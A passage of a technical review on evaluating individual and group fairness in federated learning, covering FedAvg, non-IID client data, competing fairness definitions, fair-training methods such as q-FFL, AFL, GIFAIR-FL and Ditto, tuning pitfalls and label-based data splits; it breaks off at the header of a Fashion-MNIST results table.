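# Evaluating individual and group fairness in federated learning when client data differ

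## Federated learning, uneven client data and the meanings of fairness

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that never leave the devices or institutions holding them. A central server sends the model to participants, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy on its own records and returns the altered copy, and the server merges the copies into one. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the approach in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They worked at Google and had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph makes good training data but much of it is too private to collect.

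Clients' data differ, so one shared model rarely suits every client equally well. A keyboard model can complete most people's sentences well and be nearly useless to a minority, even though its average accuracy is high. Since about 2019, researchers have proposed training methods that aim to reduce these differences, and they support them with tests of how evenly the trained model performs. Whether these tests are informative depends on how "evenly" is defined, and researchers define it in several ways, often under the same name.

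### One round of federated averaging

The standard training method is federated averaging, or FedAvg. It runs in rounds, and McMahan and colleagues describe each round as follows.

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each of them the current model, a long list of numbers written θ.
2. Each chosen client cuts its own data into small batches. For every batch it computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are, and shifts θ a little in the direction that lowers it. It goes through all its data a fixed number of times.
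3. Each client returns its altered θ to the server.
4. The server averages the returned versions number by number, with each client's weight proportional to its count of examples. The average is the θ of the next round.

Averaging clients' models works much better when every client starts from the same θ. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models on separate sets of 600 images. The average of the two models had a lower loss over the whole training set than either model alone when they started from the same values, but it was very bad when they started from different random values.

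The rounds go on until the server stops them, and their purpose is to make one quantity small:

F(θ) = p_1 F_1(θ) + p_2 F_2(θ) + … + p_K F_K(θ), with p_k = N_k / N

K is the number of clients, F_k(θ) is the average loss of the model θ on client k's data, N_k is the number of examples client k holds, and N is the total number of examples. The formula weights every example equally, so each client's weight is proportional to the number of examples it holds.

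An example with three phones shows the effect. The model is a single number θ that estimates how many minutes a phone's owner takes to answer a message. Owner A takes 10 minutes, B takes 14 and C takes 20, and each phone's loss is the squared difference between θ and its owner's time. Phone A holds 800 records, B holds 150 and C holds 50, so the weights are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The θ that minimises F is the weighted mean, 8.0 + 2.1 + 1.0 = 11.1 minutes. The loss is then 1.2 for A, 8.4 for B and 79.2 for C, but the weighted average that FedAvg minimises is only 6.2.

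C's owner is easy to predict, since a model trained only on C's phone would have zero loss. The shared model does badly on C because C has few records and they differ from A's. If C's owner had also taken 10 minutes, θ would be 10.6 and the model would do exactly as well on C as on A, even though C would still have only 50 records.

Implementations of FedAvg apply the client weight p_k at different steps. *GIFAIR-FL* (Yue, Nouiehed and Al Kontar, 2021), which proposes a training method for fairness, describes a version in which the server picks clients with probability p_k and then takes a plain average. According to the paper, a client with a small p_k has little influence whether the weight is applied in sampling or in averaging. Weighting all clients equally does not solve the problem, because the model then favours the most common type of client (Li, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2019, *Fair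 Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*).

Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, question a more basic assumption behind F, that the size-weighted mixture of clients is the right target. In their example, most of the training data comes from expensive phones, and 70% of their owners are technical people. Most of the phones that will run the model belong to a population that is only 5% technical. The model is therefore fitted to a population unlike most of its users, and low loss on the training mixture does not reveal the mismatch.

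### How client data can differ

If examples were assigned to clients at random, each client's data would be a small sample of the same whole. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed (IID), but federated data are usually non-IID. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field by Kairouz and colleagues, classifies the ways clients can differ, and most of the everyday examples below follow theirs. The digit examples in the first three rows come from *A survey on Clustered Federated Learning* (2025).

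| What differs between clients | Everyday example | The same difference in images of digits |
|---|---|---|
| Proportions of the labels (label skew) | Photographs from Australia show kangaroos; those from most other places do not | One client holds almost only 1s, another almost only 4s |
| Appearance of the same label | In winter, parked cars have snow on them in some regions only | One client's digits are upright, another's are rotated |
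| Labelling rule | Two people read the same remark, and one marks it friendly, the other rude | One client labels a picture of a 7 as "7", another labels it as "1" |
| Amount of data | One person types all day, another sends a message a week | One client has 2,000 images, another has 20 |

*Non-IID data in Federated Learning* (Jimenez, Solans and colleagues, 2024) treats the amount of data as a separate category, because two clients can draw from exactly the same distribution and still hold very different numbers of examples. As the example of the three phones showed, uneven amounts cause harm when combined with one of the other differences.

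These distinctions determine how evenly a model can perform across clients. If only the look of the inputs varies, a sufficiently good shared model can in principle learn every variant, so a client with poor results has some grounds to expect a better training method. If two clients label the same picture differently, a shared model that gives one answer must be wrong for at least one of them, and only a version adapted to each client can satisfy both. Kairouz and colleagues consider a case of label skew in which each client holds a single label. Training an accurate shared model may then be very difficult, even though each client could reach perfect accuracy alone by always predicting its one label.

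Researchers have focused on label skew, the most common type of data difference in the 235 papers that Jimenez and colleagues reviewed. This is probably because it is easy to produce by dividing the labels in a public dataset unevenly among clients. Real clients most likely differ in several of these ways at once, and Kairouz and colleagues listed what real mixtures look like as an open problem.

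### What a fairness claim can mean

Most later work builds on the definition proposed by Li and colleagues, in which one model is fairer than another if its performance is more uniform across clients. They mainly measure uniformity by the variance of test accuracy. The idea comes from wireless networks, where maximising total throughput may leave some users with hardly any service, and Li and colleagues treat the shared model as a similar service. In federated learning, uniform performance across clients is often called individual fairness, where "individual" means a client.

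They write that demanding identical accuracy on every device makes no sense because the data vary so much. For example, one client's handwriting may be illegible. They aim for a more even distribution of accuracy at the same or similar average, so remaining differences between devices don't prove unfairness. Later papers tend to omit this caveat.

Yue and colleagues extend the definition to groups. They sort the K clients into d groups, with d anywhere from 2 to K, and compute one performance figure for each group. Model 1 is fairer than model 2 if its d figures have a smaller variance. When d equals K, every client is its own group and the definition becomes individual fairness. For smaller d, the property is client-group fairness. It is weaker because perfect equality across clients implies equality between any groups of them, but groups can perform equally while the clients within them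 differ. For example, if one group contains clients with 95% and 55% accuracy and another contains two clients with 75%, both groups average 75% and the variance between groups is zero, although one of the four clients has only 55% accuracy.

Since nobody knows which mixture of clients a model will be used on, Mohri and colleagues choose the model whose loss is smallest under the least favourable mixture. The loss of a mixture is a weighted average of the clients' losses, so if every mixture is possible, the least favourable one puts all its weight on the client with the highest loss. The criterion then amounts to minimising the loss of the worst-off client. When there are very many clients, each holding little data, Mohri and colleagues recommend using clusters of clients instead of single clients, because the statistical guarantees weaken when each unit has few examples.

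In the three-phone example, the best model depends on the criterion. Each row of the table gives the model that is best by one criterion. The table uses loss, whereas most federated tests use accuracy.

| What the shared model minimises | θ (minutes) | A's loss | B's loss | C's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss weighted by data size (FedAvg) | 11.1 | 1.2 | 8.4 | 79.2 |
| Plain average of the clients' losses | 14.7 | 21.8 | 0.4 | 28.4 |
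| Highest loss of any client | 15.0 | 25.0 | 1.0 | 25.0 |
| Variance of loss across clients | 15.2 | 26.6 | 1.3 | 23.4 |

The last two rows are nearly the same, but the model with the least variance has a higher worst loss than the model above it, and B is also worse off. Its variance is lower partly because the best-served client does slightly worse.

Worst-case fairness can raise the loss of a client with predictable data to lower the loss of a client with unpredictable data. A small proof by Mohri and colleagues shows this, though they use it to argue for the criterion. Two clients have the same single input. For one client the right label is always 1; for the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model trained on the equal mixture predicts 1 with probability 3/4, which gives the clients losses of 0.29 and 0.84. The best worst-case model predicts 1 with probability 1/2 and gives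 both clients a loss of 0.69. The proof's main point is that extra data cannot close the gap between the two models' worst-case losses. But 0.69 is the lowest loss any model could have on the second client's labels, and reaching it more than doubles the first client's loss. Whether that is fair depends on whether the client with hard data has been neglected, which cannot be determined from the losses under the shared model.

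Some researchers also use "fairness" to mean giving clients rewards or better models in proportion to what they contribute. Yue and colleagues set this aside as a separate goal.

### Equal treatment by sensitive attribute

Outside federated learning, most people use "fair" to describe how algorithms treat people of different races, genders or ages. Demographic group fairness compares people who differ in such an attribute, whichever clients hold their records. Equal performance across clients does not guarantee it. *Unified Group Fairness on Federated Learning* (Zhang, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of several banks that train a loan model together. The model can serve all the banks equally well and still be much less accurate for some customers than for others. For example, if each bank's customers are 80% from one ethnic group and 20% from another, and the model is right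 for 90% of the majority and 60% of the minority, its accuracy is 84% at every bank. The variance across clients is then zero, but the accuracy gap between the two ethnic groups is 30 percentage points.

Yue and colleagues do not use the standard demographic criteria, several of which compare how often each group receives a favourable decision. They argue that these definitions cannot be extended to federated learning because it has no clear notion of an outcome that is "good" for a device. This reasoning holds for their own tasks, image classification and text prediction, because reading someone's handwriting as a "G" is only correct or incorrect, not good for the person in the way that getting a loan is.

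Yue and colleagues' claim goes too far as a statement about the whole field. They take it from Kairouz and colleagues, who made a narrower point about settings in which nobody knows the users' sensitive attributes, with language modelling and medical image classification as examples. Kairouz and colleagues suggested "equal access to effective models" as a substitute goal for those settings. A loan model trained by several banks is also federated, and it has an obvious good outcome. *FairFed* (Ezzeldin and colleagues, 2021) applies demographic criteria in federated training and treats uniform accuracy across clients as a separate aim, which a variant of the method can pursue at the same time. Yue and colleagues themselves motivate client-group fairness with groups that differ in gender, ethnicity and economic status. Accuracy can be compared between such groups without defining a good outcome,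 as long as group membership is known.

### Two words with several meanings

Before federated learning adopted the term "individual fairness", it had a meaning that did not involve accuracy or clients. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) uses it for the principle that a classifier should treat similar people similarly. The paper assumes a measure d(x, y), from 0 to 1, of how different two people are for the task at hand, and requires that the probabilities of the outcomes they face differ by no more than d(x, y). If two loan applicants are at distance 0.1, their chances of approval may differ by at most ten percentage points.

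A classifier can satisfy one of these properties while badly failing the other. A digit classifier that always answers "1" treats everyone identically, so it satisfies Dwork and colleagues' condition for any choice of d. But if 1s make up 90% of one client's images and 10% of another's, its accuracy is 90% for the first client and 10% for the second, which is very unfair by the federated definition. The two definitions also differ in whom they compare, since the individual in Dwork and colleagues' work is a person, while a federated client may be a hospital with a hundred thousand patients.

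Federated learning papers also disagree about what individual fairness means. Shi, Yu and Leung, in *Towards Fairness-Aware Federated Learning* (2021), use "individual-level fairness" to mean similar performance across clients, as Yue and colleagues do. *When the Server Steps In* (2026) keeps to Dwork and colleagues' sense. Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, in *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025), report a hybrid definition in which similar clients should get similar performance. For Zhang and colleagues, the individual is a single data point.

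"Group" causes the same problem. In *Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning* (2026), group fairness concerns race, gender or age, while "client fairness" includes preventing any client from having too much influence on the model. "Client-level fairness" is also ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues use it to mean equal accuracy across clients, whereas Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness*, use it to mean that every client gets to take part in training. A reader who meets any of these terms should check the formula the paper computes.

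### What to write down before testing

An evaluator can avoid most of this confusion by writing down, before training any model, the unit, the quantity that should be similar across units, and the comparison.

The unit of fairness may be each client, predefined groups of clients, people who share a sensitive attribute, or, as Zhang and colleagues add, clients that join after training has finished. Taik and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on fairness in federated learning and found several that never specify whether they mean to protect institutions or individual users. The difference is large when the clients are hospitals, because the hospital runs the model but its mistakes affect patients. If the unit is a group, the evaluator also has to say how clients are assigned to groups and whether large clients count for more in the group's average.

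A fairness claim needs to name the quantity being compared, because "performance" is too vague. GIFAIR-FL, for instance, penalises differences in training loss between groups but defines fairness by comparing a performance measure such as test accuracy, and a method can narrow the gap in one without narrowing the gap in the other. The claim also needs to specify how results are summarised across clients, because the model with the least variance can differ from the model with the best result for the lowest-scoring client, as in the phone example.

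The definitions of Li and colleagues and of Yue and colleagues only compare models. Neither sets a threshold for fairness, so a test built on them can show that a model is more even than FedAvg but not that it is fair. By variance alone, a model with 40% accuracy on every client also ranks as fairer than one with 90%, 80% and 70%. Li and colleagues guard against this by requiring the same or similar average accuracy, but the evaluator has to decide how similar is similar enough. A complete claim for GIFAIR-FL on handwriting might be that, on test images from three predefined groups of writers, the variance of the groups' average accuracies is smaller than under FedAvg, and accuracy averaged over all clients is at most one percentage point lower. The one-point margin is a judgement about how much accuracy is worth giving up for evenness, and it should be written down before anyone knows which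 margin would favour which method.

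## Choosing the training methods to compare and tuning them alike

A claim that one model performs more evenly than another depends on which models the experimenters compared and how well they tuned them. The fair-training methods q-FFL, AFL, TERM, GIFAIR-FL, FedMGDA+ and Ditto appear repeatedly in these comparisons. FairGrad, from 2025, is a newer alternative.

### Methods that change the clients' weights

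Most of these methods keep FedAvg's rounds and change how much each client counts. The method of Li and colleagues, q-fair federated learning (q-FFL), raises every client's loss to the power q+1 and minimises

p_1 F_1(θ)^(q+1) / (q+1) + … + p_K F_K(θ)^(q+1) / (q+1)

Client k's gradient then has weight p_k F_k^q instead of p_k. With q = 0, this is FedAvg. With q = 1, doubling a client's loss doubles its weight, and with q = 5, it multiplies the weight by 32.

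Agnostic federated learning (AFL) minimises the worst-case criterion of Mohri and colleagues, which is the model's loss under the mixture of clients that makes it highest. The server updates the mixture's weights along with the model during training. Li and colleagues show that q-FFL with a large enough q has the same objective.

Tilted empirical risk minimisation, or TERM, comes from *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020), which applies it to noisy and unbalanced data as well as to fairness. Applied to clients, it minimises

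(1/t) log( p_1 exp(t F_1(θ)) + … + p_K exp(t F_K(θ)) )

Client k's weight is then proportional to p_k exp(t F_k). For small t, the formula is roughly the average loss plus a penalty proportional to the variance of the losses, according to *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021). For large t, it approaches the largest client loss.

GIFAIR-FL starts from a penalty. For d groups of clients, Yue and colleagues minimise

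F(θ) + λ × (the sum of |L_i(θ) − L_j(θ)| over all pairs of groups)

where L_i is the plain average of the client losses in group i. This also turns out to be a change of weights. Give each group a score r, the number of groups with a lower loss minus the number with a higher loss. A client in a group of n clients then has the weight p_k + λr/n.

Yue and colleagues' example has four groups of ten clients, where group 1 has the highest loss and group 4 the lowest. The groups' scores are 3, 1, −1 and −3, so their clients' weights are p_k + 0.3λ, p_k + 0.1λ, p_k − 0.1λ and p_k − 0.3λ. (The printed formula mislabels the last two groups as group 2.) If all forty clients hold the same amount of data, p_k is 0.025, and group 4's weights stay positive only while λ is below 0.083 (λ_max in the paper). At nine-tenths of that limit, the weights are 0.0475, 0.0325, 0.0175 and 0.0025, so a client in the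 worst-served group counts 19 times as much as one in the best-served group.

The weights depend only on how the groups rank by loss, so a group whose loss is barely above the next group's gets the same extra weight as one whose loss is ten times as high. λ_max is the smallest value of p_k n/(d − 1) over all clients, so one client with very little data can cap the penalty for everyone. The ranking is also approximate in the shared-model version, because the server uses the losses clients report after local training, before it averages their models. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and note that an exact ranking would need more communication.

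The table shows the formulas applied to the three phones whose owners take 10, 14 and 20 minutes to answer a message, with each phone treated as its own group.

| Method and setting | θ (minutes) | A's loss | B's loss | C's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 11.1 | 1.2 | 8.4 | 79.2 |
| GIFAIR-FL, λ just below λ_max | 11.6 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 70.6 |
| q-FFL, q = 1 | 12.8 | 8.1 | 1.3 | 51.1 |
| TERM, t = 0.1 | 13.8 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 37.8 |
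| q-FFL, q = 5 | 14.4 | 19.1 | 0.1 | 31.7 |
| AFL | 15.0 | 25.0 | 1.0 | 25.0 |

GIFAIR-FL barely changes the model here because phone C holds only 5% of the data, which caps λ at 0.025. The table shows that q-FFL at moderate q does not focus only on the client with the largest loss, although Yue and colleagues criticise both it and AFL for doing so. The methods mostly strike different balances between the average and the worst case, so running each at a single setting compares the settings as much as the methods.

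### Methods that work on gradients

A client's gradient is the direction in which its loss rises fastest, and training moves the model the opposite way. When clients' data differ, their gradients can conflict, so a step based on a fixed weighted average of the gradients may raise some clients' losses (*AdaFed*, 2024). *FedMGDA+* (Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues, 2020) treats each client's loss as a separate objective and looks for a common descent direction, which lowers them all. The underlying rule, set out in *Federated Communication-Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024), is to choose the step that maximizes the smallest improvement among clients. Training stops when no small step lowers every client's loss, a state called Pareto stationarity.

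This rule protects the participating clients from harm, but it does not make their losses equal. For the phones, every θ between 10 and 20 is Pareto stationary, since any move helps one owner and hurts another. If training starts at θ = 0 and follows the rule strictly, it stops at 10, where A's loss is zero and C's is 100. FedMGDA+ has a setting ε that limits how far the clients' weights may move from preset values, so in practice it lies between this rule and a fixed average. *FedPCD* (2026) instead starts from the ordinary federated update and changes it only as much as needed for each client to make a minimum amount of progress.

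FairGrad, which Kharaghani, Dadras and Löfstedt (2025), in *FAIRVAR*, introduced, penalises disagreement between gradients. With n clients and F as the plain average of their losses, it minimises

F(θ) + (γ/2n) × (the sum over clients of ‖∇F_k(θ) − ∇F(θ)‖²)

The same study tests FairLoss, which penalises the variance of the losses themselves. The paper proves that the model minimising the FairLoss objective never has more loss variance than the model with the lowest average loss. The proof doesn't cover FairGrad, which has no effect on the phones. Their gradients differ by the same amounts at every θ, so the penalty is constant and the solution stays at 14.7, the same as with plain averaging, for any γ. Whether FairGrad evens out a neural network's losses has to be tested by experiment.

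### Personalised models need their own comparison

*Ditto* (2020) gives each client a personal model v_k alongside the shared model θ. The client minimises

F_k(v_k) + (μ/2) ‖v_k − θ‖²

where μ (the paper writes λ) sets how strongly the shared model holds the personal one back. At μ = 0 every client trains alone, and at very large μ everyone uses θ. With μ = 2 and FedAvg's θ, each phone's estimate lies halfway between 11.1 and its owner's own time, and the losses are 0.3, 2.1 and 19.8. No shared model can bring the highest loss below 25. Ditto beats them all here simply because it may give three answers instead of one.

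When a real test gives each client five of ten letters, a personalised model only has to tell those five apart, while a shared model has to handle all ten. But the shared model can also serve a new client that has no data yet. An evaluator should therefore report shared and personalised models in separate tables. Li and colleagues' variant, in which each client picks its favourite from several q-FFL models, belongs with the personalised models.

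Yue and colleagues report FedAvg and the fair shared-model methods in the same tables as two personalised methods, Ditto and GIFAIR-FL-Per. GIFAIR-FL-Per is a version of their own method in which each client keeps the copy it trained. They remark that Ditto is understandably more accurate than their shared model, since Ditto is personalised. The same reasoning applies to GIFAIR-FL-Per's lead over FedAvg.

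### The baselines a test needs

Plain FedAvg belongs in the shared-model table as the reference for both mean accuracy and spread. FedAvg with all clients weighted equally is easy to add. On Li and colleagues' synthetic data, the variance of test accuracy was 724 under FedAvg, 525 when the server sampled clients equally often, and 472 under q-FFL. Equal sampling achieved about four-fifths of q-FFL's reduction with no new method. On their vehicle-sensor data, the variances were 291, 267 and 48, so equal sampling achieved only a tenth of the reduction.

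The personalised table needs two more baselines. One is local-only training, in which each client trains only on its own data. If local-only models are as accurate as the federated ones, and their accuracy is as even across clients, federation has not helped these clients. The other is fine-tuned FedAvg, in which each client trains the finished shared model for a few more steps on its own data. In Ditto's experiments, fine-tuning improved on the shared model, and training the shared and personal models jointly did best. The paper adds that the right number of fine-tuning steps may be hard to choose in a real network of dissimilar devices, so an evaluator has to tune that number too.

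GIFAIR-FL's results include neither local-only training nor fine-tuned FedAvg. This is a serious gap for GIFAIR-FL-Per, because readers cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from the fairness penalty and how much from each client keeping a personal copy of the model. At λ = 0 the penalty disappears, and the method becomes FedAvg in which every client keeps the copy it trained when the server last picked it, which is essentially fine-tuned FedAvg. Yue and colleagues included zero in their search over λ, but their results tables have no row for it.

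### How tuning can manufacture a winner

Each of these methods has a setting that trades mean accuracy against evenness. Li and colleagues split each client's data into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They try nine values of q, from 0.001 to 15, and use the validation data to pick the one that reduces variance most while keeping mean accuracy within 1% of the result at q = 0. They then report accuracy on the test data. Their results for different q on the synthetic data show how much the choice of q depends on that 1% limit.

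| q | Mean accuracy (%) | Worst 10% of clients (%) | Best 10% of clients (%) | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.8 | 18.8 | 100.0 | 26.9 |
| 0.1 | 81.1 | 22.1 | 100.0 | 25.8 |
| 1 | 79.0 | 31.1 | 100.0 | 21.7 |
| 2 | 74.7 | 32.2 | 99.9 | 20.2 |
| 5 | 67.2 | 30.0 | 94.3 | 19.2 |

Spread here is the square root of the variance in the paper. The rule selected q = 1, although the table's mean test accuracy, which weights every test example equally, is 1.8 points lower at that setting than FedAvg's. If every client is weighted equally instead, accuracy falls only from 77.3% to 76.3%, which is just within the limit. Applied strictly to the table's figures, the rule would select q = 0.1, and the headline cut in variance would be 8% instead of 35%. An evaluator who sets an accuracy margin in advance therefore has to specify which kind of mean it applies to.

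Yue and colleagues borrow the rule but replace the 1% with accuracy "superior or similar" to FedAvg's. They also state it in terms of testing accuracy, although they set aside 10% of each client's data for validation. If they did select on test accuracy, the reported scores are too favourable, because they used the same data to choose the setting and to evaluate it.

The number of settings tried for each method also matters. Yue and colleagues try ten values of λ for their own method, seven of q, seven for Ditto and three of TERM's t. Suppose two methods are equally good, no setting makes a real difference, and each measured spread varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best of ten tries will be 1.5 points below the true spread and the best of three 0.8 points below. The method with ten tries will show the smaller spread 10 times out of 13. Choosing settings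 on validation data and reporting results on untouched test data removes this advantage.

Luck of this kind is too small to explain GIFAIR-FL's largest leads, such as a spread of 5.7 points against TERM's 13.8 on label-skewed letters. But a wider search has an advantage that clean test data does not remove, because a fine grid can include settings close to the accuracy limit that a coarse one misses. *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) searched 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 for TERM and selected 0.01 on both datasets, while Yue and colleagues searched 1, 2 and 5, so the two grids do not overlap. The right range depends on the size of the losses, and a best value at the end of a grid suggests that the search should go further. The 2025 study also chose most settings for the best fairness regardless of accuracy, so its q-FFL and Li and colleagues'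 q-FFL may strike quite different balances between the two.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model, can also determine which method does best. Many papers tune it on FedAvg and reuse it for every method, as Li and colleagues and the Ditto experiments mostly do. Using the same rate can still favour methods that resemble FedAvg. Li and colleagues address this by having q-FFL rescale its steps automatically as q changes.

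Tuning only the new method separately is worse. In *FeDABoost*, Kasthuri Arachchige, Boeva and Abghari (2025) compared their method with Ditto on handwritten characters. With the optimiser settings tuned for FedAvg, Ditto was consistently ahead. FeDABoost took the lead only after it got a different optimiser, AdamW, with its own learning rate. The researchers say they tried both optimisers on the other algorithms and found the original more stable with FedAvg, which is a fair reason for different settings. Still, a comparable search for Ditto might have changed the result.

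A fair procedure tries the same number of settings for every method, over a sensible range, and tunes the learning rate separately for each. It chooses among the settings using validation data and one written rule. The paper should report the search grids as well as the chosen values, because the chosen values alone do not show how thoroughly each method was tuned. *ATR-Bench* (2025), for example, lists only the chosen values, such as 0.01 for AFL.

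### Plot the whole curve

Reporting every setting avoids much of this trouble. The evaluator can plot mean accuracy against spread, with one point per setting and a line joining each method's points. Method X is better than method Y if X's curve has the lower spread at every mean accuracy both can reach. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much accuracy the user will give up for a lower spread, which a single table row would not show.

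A second plot should show the accuracy of the worst-served clients. In Li and colleagues' table, the variance in accuracy across clients keeps falling as q rises from 2 to 5, but accuracy drops from 32.2% to 30.0% for the worst tenth of clients and from 99.9% to 94.3% for the best tenth. This is levelling down, because the variance improves while both groups do worse. Yue and colleagues found a similar turning point for λ, beyond which the worse-served group stopped gaining while the better-served group lost accuracy.

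### Results under common tuning

Kharaghani and colleagues ran one of the more even-handed comparisons. They searched five learning rates and eleven values of the fairness setting, repeated the runs with five random seeds, and selected settings on validation data. They divided the data among clients using Dirichlet splits, which distribute labels at random and more unevenly as the parameter α gets smaller. The table gives test results for 100 clients on two sets of photographs at α = 0.05, the most uneven split. FairGrad* is a version of FairGrad that uses up-to-date gradients, which requires more communication.

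| Method | CIFAR-100: accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100: variance | Tiny ImageNet: accuracy (%) | Tiny ImageNet: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 67.0 | 0.88 | 59.0 | 0.47 |
| q-FFL | 66.4 | 0.90 | 58.8 | 0.56 |
| AFL | 57.5 | 4.94 | 59.3 | 3.67 |
| FairLoss | 66.5 | 0.81 | 59.1 | 0.49 |
| FairGrad | 68.9 | 0.82 | 62.1 | 0.52 |
| FairGrad* | 69.2 | 0.79 | 59.9 | 0.47 |

The paper does not state the units of variance, so only the ratios are informative. Li and colleagues had reported that q-FFL cut variance by 45% on average. In this paper, over three values of α on both datasets, q-FFL's variance was higher than FedAvg's in four cases out of six, equal in one and lower in one. AFL's variance was several times higher than FedAvg's, but this is weaker evidence against AFL than it seems, because AFL aims to help the worst-off client and the paper does not report that client's accuracy.

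FairGrad* had lower variance than FedAvg in four of the six cases, and its clearest gain was often in mean accuracy. In the CIFAR-100 column above, the variances are 0.79 and 0.88, with standard errors of 0.04 and 0.07, so the difference could be due to chance. The gap was wider at α = 0.1, where the variances were 0.77 and 0.96.

The selection rule may explain some of q-FFL's poor results. Kharaghani and colleagues choose the setting with the highest value of mean accuracy minus 1.96 times the square root of (variance / number of seeds). With five seeds, one point of standard deviation lowers the score as much as losing 0.88 points of mean accuracy. With twenty seeds the equivalent loss would be only 0.44 points, but the weight given to fairness should not depend on the number of seeds. The grid also includes q = 0.0001, at which q-FFL is practically FedAvg. A near-tie may therefore mean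 either that q-FFL cannot help on these data or that the rule selected settings where it has little effect, and the full curves would show which.

FeDABoost's tests on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, reused FedAvg's tuned settings for the shared models. When 20% of clients took part in each round, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.716 for FeDABoost, 0.694 for FedAvg and 0.689 for Ditto. With 60% taking part, FeDABoost scored 0.677 and FedAvg 0.675. Kasthuri Arachchige and colleagues write that they assessed the global model in every experiment, which leaves it unclear which of Ditto's two models was scored. The scores come from validation data.

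Rankings also change with the data. *Empirical Analysis of Privacy-Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (2025) found that AFL did well on fairness for non-IID handwritten digits and brain scans, whereas it did poorly in Kharaghani and colleagues' tables. Ditto did best on clothing images, and all the methods performed about the same on credit-card fraud data. The 2025 study measured differences in loss, while Kharaghani and colleagues measured the variance of accuracy, so the different metrics may explain part of the disagreement.

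## Splitting data by label so that clients hold different classes

Most public datasets are not divided among clients, so researchers who compare FedAvg with q-FFL or Ditto on pictures of letters or clothes have to split the pictures among simulated clients. They usually split by label, which produces label skew. Jimenez and colleagues found that 27% of the papers they reviewed used the Dirichlet split and 20% used sorted shards. The choice of split determines much of what a fairness test can find.

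### The recipes

Sorted shards take three steps.

1. Sort all the images by label.
2. Cut the sorted list into equal pieces, called shards.
3. Give every client the same number of shards, picked at random.

Suppose a researcher has 60,000 images of digits, 6,000 of each, to split among 100 clients. The researcher can cut them into 200 shards of 300 images, each containing one digit, and give each client two shards at random. Most clients then hold two digits, but about 10 hold only one because their shards match. Each digit fills 20 shards, so up to 20 clients can hold the same digit. Jimenez and colleagues therefore overstate the separation when they list sharding among the methods in which clients' classes do not overlap.

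A researcher can also fix the number of classes each client holds. For example, each client might get five letters out of ten, and then a set number of images of those letters. If the letters are picked at random, two clients share 2.5 letters on average.

Both recipes change the skew only in whole classes, while the Dirichlet split changes it smoothly. A Dirichlet distribution generates random sets of shares that add up to 100%, such as 10%, 60% and 30%. With m categories and concentration parameter α, each share averages 1/m and has a variance of (1/m)(1 − 1/m)/(mα + 1). For ten categories, the average share is 10%, with a standard deviation of 21 points at α = 0.1, 9 points at α = 1 and 3 points at α = 10.

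Researchers use these draws in two ways. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) makes one draw per client to set the proportions of the classes on that client. It divides 50,000 photographs equally among 16 clients, 3,125 each. *Private Federated Multiclass Post-hoc Calibration* (Maddock, Cormode and Maple, 2025) makes one draw per class to set how much of that class goes to each of 100 clients, so the clients end up with different amounts of data.

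The example in the table shows the difference for four clients that split 400 images each of the letters a, b, c and d. Each row is one possible Dirichlet draw, multiplied by 400.

| Skew | Draw | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 1 | 4 | 348 | 0 | 48 |
| α = 0.1 | 2 | 396 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| α = 0.1 | 3 | 0 | 16 | 224 | 160 |
| α = 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 392 | 8 | 0 |
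| α = 0.1 | Total | 400 | 756 | 232 | 212 |
| α = 10 | 1 | 72 | 136 | 108 | 84 |
| α = 10 | 2 | 120 | 64 | 128 | 88 |
| α = 10 | 3 | 100 | 112 | 56 | 132 |
| α = 10 | 4 | 84 | 128 | 80 | 108 |
| α = 10 | Total | 376 | 440 | 372 | 412 |

With one draw per client, the rows are clients and the columns are the letters a to d. At α = 0.1, client 1 has 348 images of b, 48 of d and 4 of a. Every client has 400 images, but together the clients need 756 images of b and only 400 exist. The researcher has to add a rule for letters that run out, and the rule changes the split. The same problem arises in a larger split like Chen and colleagues' at α = 0.1, where the demand for a class averages 5,000 photographs with a standard deviation of about 2,650.

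With one draw per class, the rows are letters and the columns are clients. Client 1 now has 4 images of a and 396 of b. Every image goes to exactly one client, but at α = 0.1 client sizes range from 212 to 756 images. At α = 10, every client has a reasonable number of images of every letter in both versions.

The same α therefore describes different splits, and readers of a paper that reports only α can't tell which one it used. Maddock and colleagues, for example, treat a parameter of 1 as IID. At that setting, with 100 clients and 6,000 images in a class, a client gets 60 of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 59. Dealing the images out at random would give a standard deviation of about 8.

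### Client accuracy under a label split

All these recipes deal out the images within a class at random, so the same letter looks alike on every client. No client has the untidy handwriting. Under one shared model, client k's accuracy is then, apart from chance,

A_k = π_k1 a_1 + π_k2 a_2 + … + π_kM a_M

where a_c is the model's accuracy on class c and π_kc is the share of class c in the client's test data. Two clients with the same mix of classes score the same, even if one of them has a hundred times as much data. Differences between clients are differences between classes, reweighted.

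In the extreme case, each client holds only one class. Li and colleagues use such a split to compare q-FFL with AFL, reusing a test from Mohri and colleagues on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. Of the three clients, one holds only shirts, one only pullovers and one only T-shirts. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Average | Shirt client | Pullover client | T-shirt client |
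|---|---|---|---|---|
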